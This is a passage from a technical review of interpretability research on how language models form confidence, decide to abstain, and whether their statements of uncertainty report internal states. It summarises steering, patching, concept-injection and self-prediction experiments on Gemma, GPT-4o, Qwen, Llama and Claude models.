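The best starting point is a pair of prompts that differ in little besides the model's knowledge. Known and unknown entities also differ in fame and in how ordinary their names look. Pairs of names for the same entity avoid some of these differences, and researchers could use them to test abstention as well as accuracy. For an even closer match, researchers could swap the candidate signal between the two models in the oats example, only one of which has learned the price.

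Researchers should then copy natural values in both directions and check the values the model actually reaches, because installation alone would have made Llama's direction look decisive. They should also try sets of latents across several layers and tokens, since a single latent may be one of several copies. Copying the whole hidden state shows how much of the behaviour an edit there could transfer, while random changes of the same size show how much comes from disturbance alone. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a small contribution from none, and 148 pairs were too few to do this for the published latents.

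Even an exchange of natural values can succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could respond to interventions. Liu and Chen switched them off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

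Checking how natural the edited hidden state looked did not identify these cases. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the other interventions did. A better check was to restrict later neurons to their natural ranges and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This detected the false successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROCs fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

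Hidden pathways mainly cast doubt on positive results, such as Llama's high installation score. They cannot easily explain why natural values of the published latents had so little effect. They may also be uncommon. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity in later neurons. But the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of optimised intervention on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, so researchers need to check each case.

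Most of these experiments counted refusals, but a model can refuse because it is generally reluctant to answer. A signal of missing knowledge should also affect the model's bets and searches, and it should not make the model refuse questions it can answer from a supplied passage.

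## How confidence forms and whether it governs abstention

Confidence applies to a specific answer, unlike familiarity, which applies to a name. Suppose a model has answered "three shillings" to the question about oats, and someone asks how likely that answer is to be correct. A team at Google DeepMind has studied where the model's rating comes from and whether confidence determines when a model declines to answer. Most of the team's experiments on model internals used Gemma 3 27B, Google's open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

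### Stored confidence and confidence computed on request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of how a model produces a confidence rating. On the just-in-time account, the model works out its confidence only after it reads the request for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer. On the cached-retrieval account, the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result in its hidden states, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Only the second account makes the rating a report of something the model had already registered.

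The researchers gave Gemma trivia questions together with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The two most important tokens in this prompt are the line break right after the answer and the final colon, after which the model writes its rating. The rating instructions come after the line break, so they cannot affect the hidden state there, and any confidence it contains must have formed before the request.

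The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave before, and this wording might itself lead the model to start judging the answer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the state at the line break is exactly what it would be if the model had just written the answer, but this is only true if all the earlier text is the same too. The experiments therefore show that confidence can form without a request for a rating, but not whether it forms in every ordinary reply.

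### What each intervention rules out

For steering, the researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did nothing. These results count against the idea that the line break plays no part in the rating, and the order of the layers suggests that information passes from there to the colon. (The stronger of the two main settings took the hidden state outside its natural range, although the paper describes it as within range.)

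Kumaran and colleagues used patching to test whether the stored state is enough to restore a confidence rating. They first replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which removed the information about what the answer was, and the model's ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4 per cent at the next token. The line break is therefore not just one of many positions that hold the same information. The researchers expected the recovery to be partial, because the corrupted answer still affected every other position.

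Changing a hidden state can change a model's rating even if the model doesn't ordinarily rely on that state. The researchers tested for this with noising, which replaces the hidden state at the line break with its average over confident and unconfident answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, so Gemma relies on the state to some extent.

In the swap experiment, the researchers transplanted the line-break state from one question to another. A state from an unconfident answer lowered the rating of a confident one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of an unconfident one, though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two equally confident answers did not produce these shifts. A general disturbance to the model might explain the effects of the other interventions, but it can't explain this pattern. Kumaran and colleagues also claim to have ruled out features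 of the content that merely correlate with confidence, but that claim is too strong. Unconfident answers probably concern more obscure subjects, so transplanting a familiarity signal could shift ratings in the same directions. Swapping only between equally familiar subjects would be a stricter test.

Attention blocking tested the just-in-time account most directly. When the researchers stopped the final colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10 per cent of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked a control token. Evidently, the model does not compute confidence at the colon from the original text. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21 per cent of ratings. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20 per cent, and did so in earlier layers. Information seems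 to flow from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

The result was less clear with the longer prompt, where blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the more than a hundred tokens in between. When the researchers stopped every later token from reading the answer, 70 per cent of ratings changed. Letting only the line break read it reduced this to 40 per cent. The line break carries a substantial share of the information, but other tokens also seem to read the answer directly. Some of them come after the start of the rating instructions, so the model could still be doing part of the evaluation only when asked for a rating.

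Most of the findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swaps at the line break worked, but noising had no effect. Probes detected confidence information throughout the later part of the model's written reasoning, so the line break may have held one of several copies.

### Confidence beyond token probabilities

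The stored signal could simply summarise how probable the answer's tokens were. Decision neuroscientists would call this a first-order account of confidence, because the same evidence selects the answer and sets the confidence in it. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer.

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean, the lowest and the last, together explained 10 per cent of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38 per cent, so token probabilities are only a small part of what determines the rating. The extra 38 per cent is consistent with the model evaluating its answer but does not prove that it does, because the hidden state could also encode the topic or how obscure the subject is. The figure also measures how much the hidden state helps predict the rating, not whether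 the answer is true. Mean token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the stored signal affects anything besides ratings. They showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98 per cent of the right answers, but also 68 per cent of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its earlier confidence ratings predicted this better (0.74), and a probe at the line break was more accurate still (0.89).

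Patching the line-break state after corrupting the answer also restored some of Gemma's ability to detect errors. The same position therefore influences both ratings and yes-or-no judgements, as we would expect if the state were about the answer and not just which rating words to use. The state was less closely related to whether Gemma knew the right answer. When Gemma revised a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the revision would be right with an AUROC of only 0.61, though ratings and token probabilities did no better than chance.

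### Confidence measured before abstention is possible

Neither of those experiments let the model decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gave models that option on 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four answer choices. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the choices included plausible names and "Golden Gate". The main results come from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model first released in 2024.

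In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice after temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They picked the constant to make confidence match accuracy on a separate set of questions. Because the model could not abstain in this phase, this confidence measure cannot include any inclination to abstain.

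Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its accuracy was 69.1 per cent on those it answered, compared with 63.7 per cent on the full set when it could not abstain.

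Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a process with two stages. The model first forms a degree of confidence, C, and then compares it with a threshold. They estimated the threshold with a logistic regression:

P(abstain) = σ(a − bC)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Abstaining and answering are equally likely when C = a/b. With the other predictors at their average values, the full regression for GPT-4o gives a ≈ 4.03 and b ≈ 5.26, so the indifference point is about 77 per cent. At 50 per cent confidence, the formula predicts abstention 80 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent confidence it still predicts abstention a third of the time, so the threshold is a gradual one. (The coefficients listed for a regression on confidence alone would put the indifference point at about 56 per cent, which is hard to square with the reported figure.)

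To check whether the model was instead abstaining on questions that are hard for everyone, or that have a certain style, the researchers added measures of each question's difficulty, its subject matter and wording, and how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, so much of GPT-4o's abstention remained unexplained. Phase 2 also shows only a correlation, so something else could lower confidence and separately cause abstention.

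### Steering Gemma between answering and abstaining

Phase 3 was meant to provide the causal evidence. It used Gemma because the researchers needed access to hidden states. For each question with the abstention option available, they calculated a margin:

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

where C₁ to C₄ are the probabilities of the four answers and C₅ is the probability of abstaining. They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions with large margins, subtracted the average for 25 with small margins, and used the result to steer the last token before the answer. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent.

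The way the researchers built the vector limits what this result can show. The vector separates cases where answering beat abstaining by a wide margin from cases where the margin was narrow, and the researchers added it just before the model chose between the two. A vector that represented only an inclination to pick option 5 would also have separated these cases and produced the same change.

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to argue that steering changes confidence more than it changes policy. Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into parts that pass through different intermediate variables. To find one part, researchers estimate how much the cause changes the intermediate variable and how much that variable changes the outcome, then multiply the two estimates.

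Their main intermediate variable, or mediator, was

M₁ = (change in the best answer's probability) − (change in C₅)

Each unit of steering raised M₁ by about 0.11, and each unit of M₁ lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product of these two effects was −0.55, or 67.1 per cent of the total effect of −0.82. A second mediator measured how much steering changed the relationship between the best answer's probability and abstention. It accounted for another 26.2 per cent, which the researchers interpreted as a change in policy.

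But M₁ is the change in the margin m, and Gemma abstained exactly when m fell below 0, because it always chose the most probable option. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstention had 0.25. If steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.35, M₁ is −0.17 and Gemma abstains. This is true whether steering lowered Gemma's confidence in the answer or only made it more likely to abstain at the same level of confidence. M₁ would count both as a change in confidence, so it can't separate the two stages.

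Kumaran and colleagues make much the same point about Phase 4. They argue that confidence measured while abstention is available already reflects the decision whether to abstain, so they rely on the Phase 1 measure instead. The objection applies equally to their mediator in Phase 3.

The accuracy results don't support the confidence interpretation either. Under the strongest push towards abstention, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59.2 per cent of those right. Under the strongest push towards answering, it answered 93 per cent and got 53.7 per cent of those right. Accuracy was only 5.5 percentage points higher when Gemma abstained far more often, a difference that a general change in willingness to answer could also produce.

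The experiment does show that intermediate layers contain a direction with strong, graded control over abstention. To show that this direction represents confidence, the researchers could derive it from Phase 1, which had no option 5, and apply it in Phase 2. They used Phase 2 states because they wanted the direction that operates during the decision, but as a result the vector also contains information about the decision itself.

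### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, the models were told to answer only if they were more than T per cent confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with T, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions the models would answer. For GPT-4o, adding Phase 1 confidence to a regression that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

Setting difficulty aside, the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain is

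T₅₀ = scale × C + shift

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. The table compares all four models, with confidence and thresholds in per cent.

| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Indifference point in Phase 2 | Scale | Shift | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
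| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |

DeepSeek came close to following the instruction, while GPT-4o was far more cautious than the prompt required. At 50 per cent confidence, GPT-4o's T₅₀ is about −8, so the fitted model predicts that it will abstain more than half the time even when the threshold is zero.

This experiment avoids the circularity of Phase 3. The researchers set T in the prompt and measured confidence earlier, without an abstention option, so neither value includes the probability of option 5. The results show that an instruction can shift a model's policy while its earlier confidence still influences which questions it answers. This supports the two-stage model better than the mediation analysis does.

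This is still weaker evidence than a direct test of confidence, because the researchers manipulated the threshold but only observed the confidence. We also cannot tell from the formula whether a model compares two quantities. A demanding instruction might make the model more likely to abstain on every question, while evidence for one option makes it more likely to answer. Adding those two influences gives the same equation as comparing confidence with a gradual threshold.

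The abstention policy also depends on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100 per cent. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4 per cent of questions in Phase 2. A model may have usable confidence and still not act on it unless a prompt elicits that behaviour.

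### Stated confidence and the weak link to truth

After Phase 1, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked for a rating on the same ten-class scale as in the trivia experiments. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even after the regression included option probabilities, difficulty and the other controls. Option probabilities also added information that the ratings lacked. For Gemma, the rating predicted abstention better than option probabilities did.

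This makes it harder to explain abstention by output probabilities alone. The models gave the ratings in a separate prompt with no option to abstain, so the result doesn't depend on the probability of option 5 either. But the ratings were poor at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 on the test questions, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the option probabilities. Gemma's rating, at 0.53, was barely better than guessing. Because the ratings predict abstention well but correctness badly, they could reflect a general reluctance that lowers ratings and encourages abstention on the same questions.

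Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer in Phase 1. The probes explained 58 per cent of the variation in option-based confidence and 39 per cent of the variation in stated ratings, and most of the variation they explained in each measure could not be predicted from the other. The best probe for correctness, however, had an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information it added to the two confidence measures predicted abstention at about chance level (AUROC 0.51).

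An internal confidence signal can be inaccurate and still count as an epistemic state, since a model can be wrong about how much it knows. Difficult questions with plausible wrong options may also leave little to detect. But given the low figure, Gemma's decision to abstain on these questions shouldn't be taken as a sign that it knows which answers are wrong.

Another result fits poorly with the claim that confidence is the main cause. The same hidden state predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers removed everything the two confidence measures could explain. Controlling for the full set of option probabilities lowered this only to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues do not know what the remaining signal is. It may reflect whether any of the options looks like a proper answer, since the Phase 2 prompt told the model to abstain if it saw no clearly correct option. An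 option such as "Golden Gate" might affect that judgement without changing the model's confidence in its first choice.

### Signals before and after the answer

The experiments seem to disagree about where confidence is located in the model's token sequence. Steering at the last token before the answer affected abstention. Steering, patching and noising at that same position did not affect the model's stated confidence in its trivia answers, but they did at the line break after the answer.

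Part of the explanation is which behaviour the researchers measured. A model that can abstain has to choose whether to do so before it answers, and the hidden state at the last token produces that choice directly. A rating comes after the answer, when the answer is already part of the model's input. In the trivia experiments, the prompt already contained the answer, so changing the hidden state before the answer could not change the answer itself, and Gemma could still evaluate "three shillings" afresh at the line break.

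The question format matters too. In multiple choice, the model reads all four candidate answers before it chooses, so it can evaluate them in advance. With an open question, it has no answer to evaluate until it writes one. Consistent with this, the state before the answer explained about 20 per cent of the variation in stated ratings on open trivia questions and 39 per cent on multiple-choice questions. For multiple choice, the state at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained none of the variation.

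In their work on error detection, Kumaran and colleagues compare the two signals to recall and recognition. Someone trying to remember a name may produce the wrong one and then recognise that it is wrong. Similarly, a model could have a generation signal, which reflects how strongly it favours an answer while producing it, and an evaluation signal, which reflects how well the completed answer fits the question. Multiple-choice questions would let the model do some of the evaluation before it answers.

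This account reconciles the results, but no one has tested it directly. Researchers could have a model answer an open question and then let it withdraw the answer. If the state at the line break is a general evaluation, swapping it between questions should change how often the model withdraws as well as how it rates itself. They could also check whether the direction that controls abstention before the model answers changes its ratings afterward.

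### Components that inflate stated confidence

Later components might distort a reasonable stored confidence into a misleading rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give ratings near the maximum more than 90 per cent of the time. It attributes this to a failure to read out information that the models have. As evidence, it cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the directions for calibration and stated confidence were at right angles in the residual stream.

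Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components responsible for overconfidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the prompt with the right one, and measured how much its preference for high confidence ratings over low ones changed. They then selected the cases where the right answer sharply lowered confidence and traced the connections that accounted for the drop.

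The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the total in each model, alone reproduced at least 70 per cent of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the preference for high ratings. The components that mattered were mostly feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers, acting at the last token before the rating. In Qwen, they overlapped little with the components that retrieve the facts.

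Zhao and colleagues also tried other replacements. In one example, Qwen had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

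The researchers conclude that the circuit raises the model's confidence in its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. Part of this pattern would also appear in a model with a false belief. If Qwen represents Feilden as an architect, its confidence should fall for every other occupation, including the right one. But if the state were graded, confidence should fall much more for "board game" than for "politician", and the average drops were almost the same. The circuit therefore looks more like a coarse preference for the model's own answer than a graded estimate. The selection of cases limits this conclusion, though. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on cases where the right answer had raised confidence, they found a separate circuit that shared none of the ten most important components.

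Weakening the components reduced overconfidence considerably. On one set of questions, steering lowered the average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11. But a model that is usually wrong becomes better calibrated if it lowers all its ratings, so this does not show that the new ratings track the model's knowledge. On another set, NQOpen, both models answered about 20 per cent of questions correctly. A constant rating of 20 per cent would give a Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of about 0.16. After steering, the best scores were 0.159 for Qwen and 0.199 for Llama, so neither was clearly better than the constant rating.

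The two findings about stated confidence could both be right. A model might store an evaluation after its answer, as Gemma seems to, and late components might then raise the rating. Nobody has yet looked for both mechanisms in the same model.

Other late components adjust the next-token distribution instead of a stated rating. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons lengthen the residual-stream vector in directions that barely affect any token's score. The model then rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks all the scores together. For example, three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the scores changes these to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which spreads out the distribution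 without changing the order of the tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from overall word frequencies, which models tend to fall back on when they are unsure. In repeated passages, entropy neurons made the models less certain that the repetition would continue, which reduces the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. Models therefore have components dedicated to hedging next-token predictions, though the activity of these neurons doesn't indicate what the uncertainty is about.

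## Whether statements about uncertainty report an internal state

When researchers swapped the hidden state after Gemma's answer, the model's confidence rating changed, so the rating depended partly on something inside the model. Researchers have not tested most statements of doubt this way. When a chatbot writes "I'm not certain" about the price of oats, the statement may reflect only a guess that anyone could make, that a language model won't have that information.

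To count as a report of an internal state, a statement about uncertainty must change when the state changes and the text stays the same. It must also be more accurate than the judgment of an outsider who sees the same text, because otherwise the text alone could explain it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds two stricter criteria. First, the state must affect the statement by some route other than the model's earlier output, because a model could infer the state by rereading its own words, as any reader could. Second, the model must internally represent that it is in the state before describing it. For example, if researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Lindsey's experiments provide only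 indirect evidence that models meet this second criterion.

### Concept injection

A model's statements about its own uncertainty are hard to check because nobody knows its actual internal state. Concept injection avoids this by putting a known state into the model. Lindsey asked Claude models to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words to get a vector for "bread". In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, then added the vector to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

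A trial counted as a success only if the model's output reported an injection before using the word for the injected concept, and then identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

The vectors might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question, but they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because that let it mention bread, but the detection rate was still 18 per cent when another version of the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

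The effect is fragile. The model usually failed to detect weak injections, while very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of those without. Only 2 of its 50 replies after an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent details, such as a thought feeling "intense".

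### What the models detect

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time. Its other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

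Their controls also show that an injection can easily produce false claims. At one layer and strength where Qwen often detected injections, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. It added trials without any injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both detected ordinary injections, often classified these trials as injections too. The models still could not tell the two cases apart when "manipulated through the text" was offered as a third answer. They may therefore be responding to anything irregular.

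Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection would not prove introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state's length exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about the model's thoughts. This is a good objection to calling the ability self-awareness, but it matters less here, because the rule's output would still depend on an internal state that an outside reader cannot see. If a similarly simple mechanism printed "I'm not certain" whenever the model lacked an answer, its output would be a useful report.

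Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Features soon after the injected layer respond to the injection and suppress later features that promote the answer "No". The model therefore answers "No" by default, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku refused by default.

This ability appears only after the model's initial training on text. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model family, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. But later training also seems to suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent.

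### Signals that never reach the text

In those experiments, the injection usually continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking about the injection. The model could therefore answer only from what it had stored at earlier tokens. The text of the first exchange was the same in every trial.

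With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, so the model's answers suggested that it had detected nothing. But the researchers found a clear signal when they applied the logit lens to earlier layers. The difference between trials with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and shrank sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in cases where their models answered no.

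Changing the prompt made more of the signal appear in the output. After reading a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so no single prompt reliably reveals what a model has registered. Injection also made Qwen up to 26 percentage points more likely to answer yes to factual questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general disturbance to the model's answers when it is unsure.

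The hidden states also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best prompt, the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice was 1.66 bits, out of a possible 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognises them as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their data support it, since the information about the concept was greatest with a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance.

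A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent, and the same probably applies to uncertainty. As the Bielik models' invented biographies suggest, a model could give an unhedged answer about the oats even if it had registered the gap.

### Self-prediction and outside prediction

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not written, such as what the second letter of their response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. A model that would have continued with "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

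The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same examples, and then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model to predict | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had an advantage in predicting itself, so general ability can't explain the result. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on answers from a Claude model to change its behaviour, and included no further questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions therefore partly followed a change inside the model, as they should if they report an internal state.

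The models could not, however, predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's pressure (74.5 per cent accuracy, against 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o).

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open-weight models. They measured a model's preference between two similar sentences directly as

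D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

and compared it with the model's answer when asked which was the better English sentence. If the answer reports the model's own preference, it should match that model's D better than the D of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. It did not. The correlation between answers and preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, even for nonsense text with no correct continuation.

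Both results can be right, because the experiments differ. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their models for the task, while Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models in Binder's study did little better than always giving the most common answer.

The choice of outsider also matters. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict its own behavior better just because no other model in the comparison is as similar to it. Song and colleagues controlled for this similarity. Repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with a near-twin as the outsider would show how much of the advantage remains.

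Finally, the questions require different computations. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model answers their question by self-simulation, which means working out internally what it would write and then finding the second letter. The question about sentences is about English, so a model can answer it from what it has learned about grammar, without calculating and comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences. Self-knowledge is more likely when the model already computes the relevant quantity while producing its answer.

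Confidence in a short answer may be such a quantity. In a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, models predicted whether they would answer correctly. Binder and colleagues report that the study included a comparison with outside models. The results were mixed but generally favoured self-prediction. This is close to the test that the oats example calls for, but the models in the study were about as capable as GPT-3.

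An outside predictor can be much simpler than another language model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to classify how strongly their hidden states favoured a stored fact, such as Paris being France's capital, over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues gave a linear probe only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probe was right 50 per cent of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the models themselves were right 46 and 48 per cent of the time. The models' accuracy therefore did not show that they had examined their own beliefs.

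### Describing a spread of answers

A good report of uncertainty would say which answers the model considers possible and how likely each one is. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can give such a description. They define an ideal summary S of sampled answers A₁ to Aₙ by

I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; B) = I(S ; B)

where B is one more answer from the same model and I is mutual information. In other words, the summary should reveal as much about the next answer as the samples do.

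To estimate how closely a summary matches the model's range of answers, the researchers hide a word in a new answer and ask a second model to fill it in. The second model sees either the summary or 50 sampled answers, and the score measures how much its predictions differ between the two cases. Suppose a model gives the price of the oats as three shillings in 60 per cent of its answers, four in 30 per cent and five in 10 per cent. After seeing the samples, the second model would fill in "It cost ___ shillings" with those odds. The summary "three shillings" would make "three" look nearly certain, so it would score badly. "Probably three, perhaps four, less likely five" would score much better.

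The score was higher for complete summaries than for ones that left out some possibilities in 94 per cent of cases. A language model asked to rate the summaries gave the complete ones a higher rating in only 48 per cent.

Even the best reasoning models in the study struggled to describe the spread of their own answers. They could summarise it faithfully if they first sampled many answers. Such summaries are useful to a reader, but someone else with the same samples could presumably write them too, so they do not show that the model has access to an internal state.

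The failure may occur because a model produces an answer one token at a time. Its next-token distribution is available at each step, but its distribution over complete answers need not be stored anywhere in a single run. The fine-tuned models in Binder and colleagues' experiment had an easier task. When Llama predicted the second letter of a one-word answer, its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for an outside model.

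Even a perfect summary of a model's answers would not explain why they vary. In an example from Kirchhof and colleagues, a model asked for the main city of France lists Paris, Toulouse and Marseille. The reason could be missing knowledge or the ambiguity of the word "main".

To report an internal state accurately, a model also has to choose suitable words. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used controlled stories to test whether models choose epistemic expressions, such as "might" and "must", that fit the strength of the evidence. The models' performance was limited and not robust. A badly chosen "probably" may therefore reflect a weak grasp of the word rather than the absence of an internal state. Numerical ratings and bets partly avoid this problem.

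### Hedging as a style

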